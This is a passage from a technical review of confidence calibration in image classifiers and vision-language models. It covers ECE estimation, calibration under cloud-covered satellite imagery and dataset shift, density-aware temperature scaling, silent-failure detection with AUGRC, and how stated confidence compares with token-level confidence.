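Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins used to estimate ECE determined whether it rose or fell with the error rate of the BiT models after temperature scaling. If 40,000 test images are split equally into 100 bins of 400, the measured accuracy of a bin has a standard deviation from chance alone of 0.025 when its true accuracy is 50%, but only 0.011 when it is 95%. This noise adds more to the ECE of less accurate models, and it grows with the number of bins.

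Even when a correlation across a group of models is real, any one model can be far from the trend. For example, temperature scaling greatly reduced ConvNeXt's ECE without changing its accuracy.

Accuracy can still be the better basis for choosing between two models. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models, one with an error rate 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower, assuming that users can reject a low-confidence prediction for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty at every rejection rate up to 70%. However, the comparison covers only the total penalty, and the more accurate model may still be too confident when it is wrong.

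### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 frozen image encoders, each with a linear classifier trained on its output. Eight encoders had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and the last was an untrained baseline. The two pretrained groups were indistinguishable on clean images in both accuracy and ECE.

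On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, simulated cloud at the third level of severity raised mean ECE from 0.023 to 0.44 for the satellite group and from 0.024 to 0.25 for the other group. Rankings on clean data did little to predict rankings at that level. Minderer and colleagues had found much more agreement between clean and shifted ImageNet data, but they studied models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the two results need not conflict.

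At the highest severity, mean accuracy fell to 0.15 while the models remained overconfident. A rule that rejected low-confidence predictions still accepted almost every image. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

ECE and OCE also converge under severe cloud. If a cloud hid the ground completely, a classifier with ten equally common classes would be right 10% of the time at any level of confidence. Apart from chance variation, its ECE would then equal its OCE, which is its mean confidence minus 0.1. Under light cloud, much of the scene is still visible and the two measures differ.

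### Temperatures that vary with the input

A single temperature chosen on ID data cannot suit both clear and cloudy images. Li and Hoiem tried raising the temperature for images that a separate detector scored as novel, but when they fitted the weight of that score on only familiar images, it usually came out as 0. The method worked well when they also used unfamiliar images to fit the weight.

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, developed a related method called density-aware calibration. It divides the logits for input x by

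$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\,s_l(x)$$

Here s_l(x) is the distance between the features of x at layer l and those of its k-th nearest training input, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The weights w_l cannot be negative, so a greater distance never raises confidence. Fitting requires only ID data. In the first example, a ten-class network with logits of 5, 3 and eight 0s gave "truck" a probability of 0.84. For an unfamiliar image with the same logits but S(x) = 3, that probability would be 0.33. Accuracy does not change, as with ordinary temperature scaling.

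Tomani and colleagues combined the method with five existing calibration methods on 12 networks, and it lowered ECE in 59 of the 60 combinations. The table shows some results with temperature scaling. Each value is an average over clean images and images at five levels of corruption, all of which have valid labels.

| Network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | With density |
|---|---|---|---|
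| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.193 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.344 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 0.117 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.038 |

The vision transformer was already well calibrated, and this combination did not improve it. A different combination reduced its ECE to 0.033.

Unlike KDN, the method does not guarantee low confidence far from the data. It normalises the features before comparing them. If that means scaling them to a common length, no distance can exceed twice that length, so S(x) has an upper limit. A ReLU network's logits have no upper limit, so confidence can still approach 1 along a ray.

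Density-aware calibration had less favourable results in a larger test with realistic changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, with changes such as new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. The method improved calibration substantially on mammograms, worsened it in some combinations on tissue images, and had little effect on several other datasets.

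For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues got better results with a simpler step, adding pictures of textures unrelated to any of the tasks to the calibration data. About one texture for every ten ID images was usually a good balance. Temperature scaling with these pictures worked at least as well under shift as a method designed for the purpose, though it often worsened ID calibration. The pictures did not help ensembles and often harmed them.

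They also found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained for general use) were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both ID and shifted images. Based on an additional test, they attributed the advantage to pretraining rather than model size. This is compatible with the BiT results, which compared models with different amounts of pretraining, not pretrained models with models trained from scratch.

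### Silent failures

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked which scores best expose silent failures, which are confident errors that are hard to detect, in the convolutional network VGG-13 and a vision transformer. Their training sets included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They grouped the OOD datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the training set in the features of CLIP, a separate image and text model.

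Confidence and other scores based on the class probabilities were best at detecting the networks' own errors on both architectures. For OOD images, scores based on distances and angles between features did well on VGG-13 under stronger shifts, while the best scores on the transformer were based on gradients or on how well the features could be reconstructed from a compressed version. So confidence is a good score for detecting the errors that MMC* averages over, but often not for detecting the inputs that OCE averages over.

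AUGRC, one of their two main measures, is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged as the user accepts more predictions. Every OOD input counts as wrong. For CIFAR-10, the best values without repeated random runs of the network, apparently in thousandths, were 3.9 on the ordinary test set, 163 with CIFAR-100 images added and 287 with images of house numbers added.

AUGRC depends heavily on how many OOD images are in the test, so these values do not show that house numbers caused more confident errors than CIFAR-100. When a share ρ of the inputs are failures, even a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of ρ²/2, because a user who accepts more and more inputs eventually accepts the failures too. If half the inputs are failures, the minimum is 0.125, or 125 on this scale. AUGRC also uses only the ranking of the confidences, so an error at a confidence of 0.6 can be a silent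 failure if most correct predictions are at 0.5.

### Confidence in words

A language model can express confidence through the probability that the softmax function gives each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer, or through a statement in the answer, such as "I am 90% sure". The two can differ. For example, a model might answer "B" to a multiple-choice question with a token probability of 0.6 and then write that it is 95% confident.

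*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) measured the stated confidence of models that answer questions about images, and reported both ECE and accuracy. ECE was above 0.25 in most settings for general instruction-following models and models trained to reason in text. On MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, these models were overconfident across a wide range of stated confidence. Models trained to reason about images were better calibrated. The tests included GPT-4.1 and other models from that period, so the figures may not apply to later ones.

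The study's ECE covers right and wrong answers together, but it still puts a lower bound on mean confidence on errors. Suppose a model is right half the time and has an ECE of 0.25, all of it from overconfidence. By the bound linking ECE to MMC*, its mean stated confidence on wrong answers is at least 0.5. OCE has no direct counterpart here, because an open question has no fixed list of classes and so no class priors.

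### Comparison with the image benchmarks

Only the figures for misclassified CIFAR images are directly comparable with those of Dey and colleagues, because both are averages over errors on the standard test images.

| Network | CIFAR-10: error rate | MMC* | CIFAR-100: error rate | MMC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, 2016 | 5.0% | 0.80 | 20.7% | 0.66 |
| Parent transformer, 2025 | 1.9% | 0.76 | 13.3% | 0.46 |

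On CIFAR-10, the newer network makes 61% fewer errors, but its mean confidence on them is only 5% lower. On CIFAR-100, the number of errors and the mean confidence on them are both about a third lower. Each network's mean covers its own errors, so comparing the means does not show how confidence changed on any given image.

The OOD figures are harder to compare because the two studies used different inputs. For CIFAR-100, mean confidence on noise was 0.77 in the 2016 study and 0.06 for the transformer, but the first study used Gaussian noise and the second used uniform noise. The other OOD images were scenes in one study and house numbers in the other.

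The papers also compute ECE differently. Minderer and colleagues use 100 bins with equal numbers of images, Hekler and colleagues use 15 such bins, and Tomani and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. More importantly, an ECE measured on labelled images cannot be converted into an OCE on images that belong to no class.

The 2025 and 2026 studies of image classifiers described here use ECE, proper scores such as the Brier score, or ranking measures as their main results, not OCE or MMC*. MMC* would be easy to add because Hekler and colleagues have published their models' predictions, and averaging confidence over the wrong ones requires no further training. OCE would require running the models on new images. It would be especially interesting for ConvNeXt, whose general underconfidence could also lower its OCE.
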